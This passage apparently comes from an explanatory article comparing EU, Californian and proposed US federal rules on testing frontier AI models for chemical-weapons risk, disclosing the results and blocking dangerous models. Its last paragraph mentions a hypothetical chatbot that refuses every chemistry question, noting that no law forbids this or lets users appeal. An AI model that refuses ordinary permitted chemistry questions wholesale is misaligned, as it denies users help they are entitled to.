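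The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks." Its code of practice, which companies may sign as a way to show they comply, requires signatories to always assess certain risks, including CBRN risks. Signatories report their assessments and safeguards to the EU's AI Office, and may publish only summaries. Sofi argues that no law specifically covers the companies' weapons tests, but for signatories the code comes fairly close to the confidential disclosure he wants. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

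California's law, as enacted in 2025, covers expert-level help with chemical weapons only as part of a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Helping someone poison one person would fall outside that definition and below Anthropic's own thresholds. The law lets a developer redact parts of its published framework to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

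Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which goes further than Sofi's proposal. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A regulator that could block a model could also press its developer for better chemistry safeguards, but approving a whole model is very different from deciding whether it should answer a question about a leftover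 drum.

The European and Californian duties concern harm that a model might help cause. A developer whose chatbot refused every chemistry question would not breach these duties, which also give users no right to an explanation of a refusal or an appeal against it.
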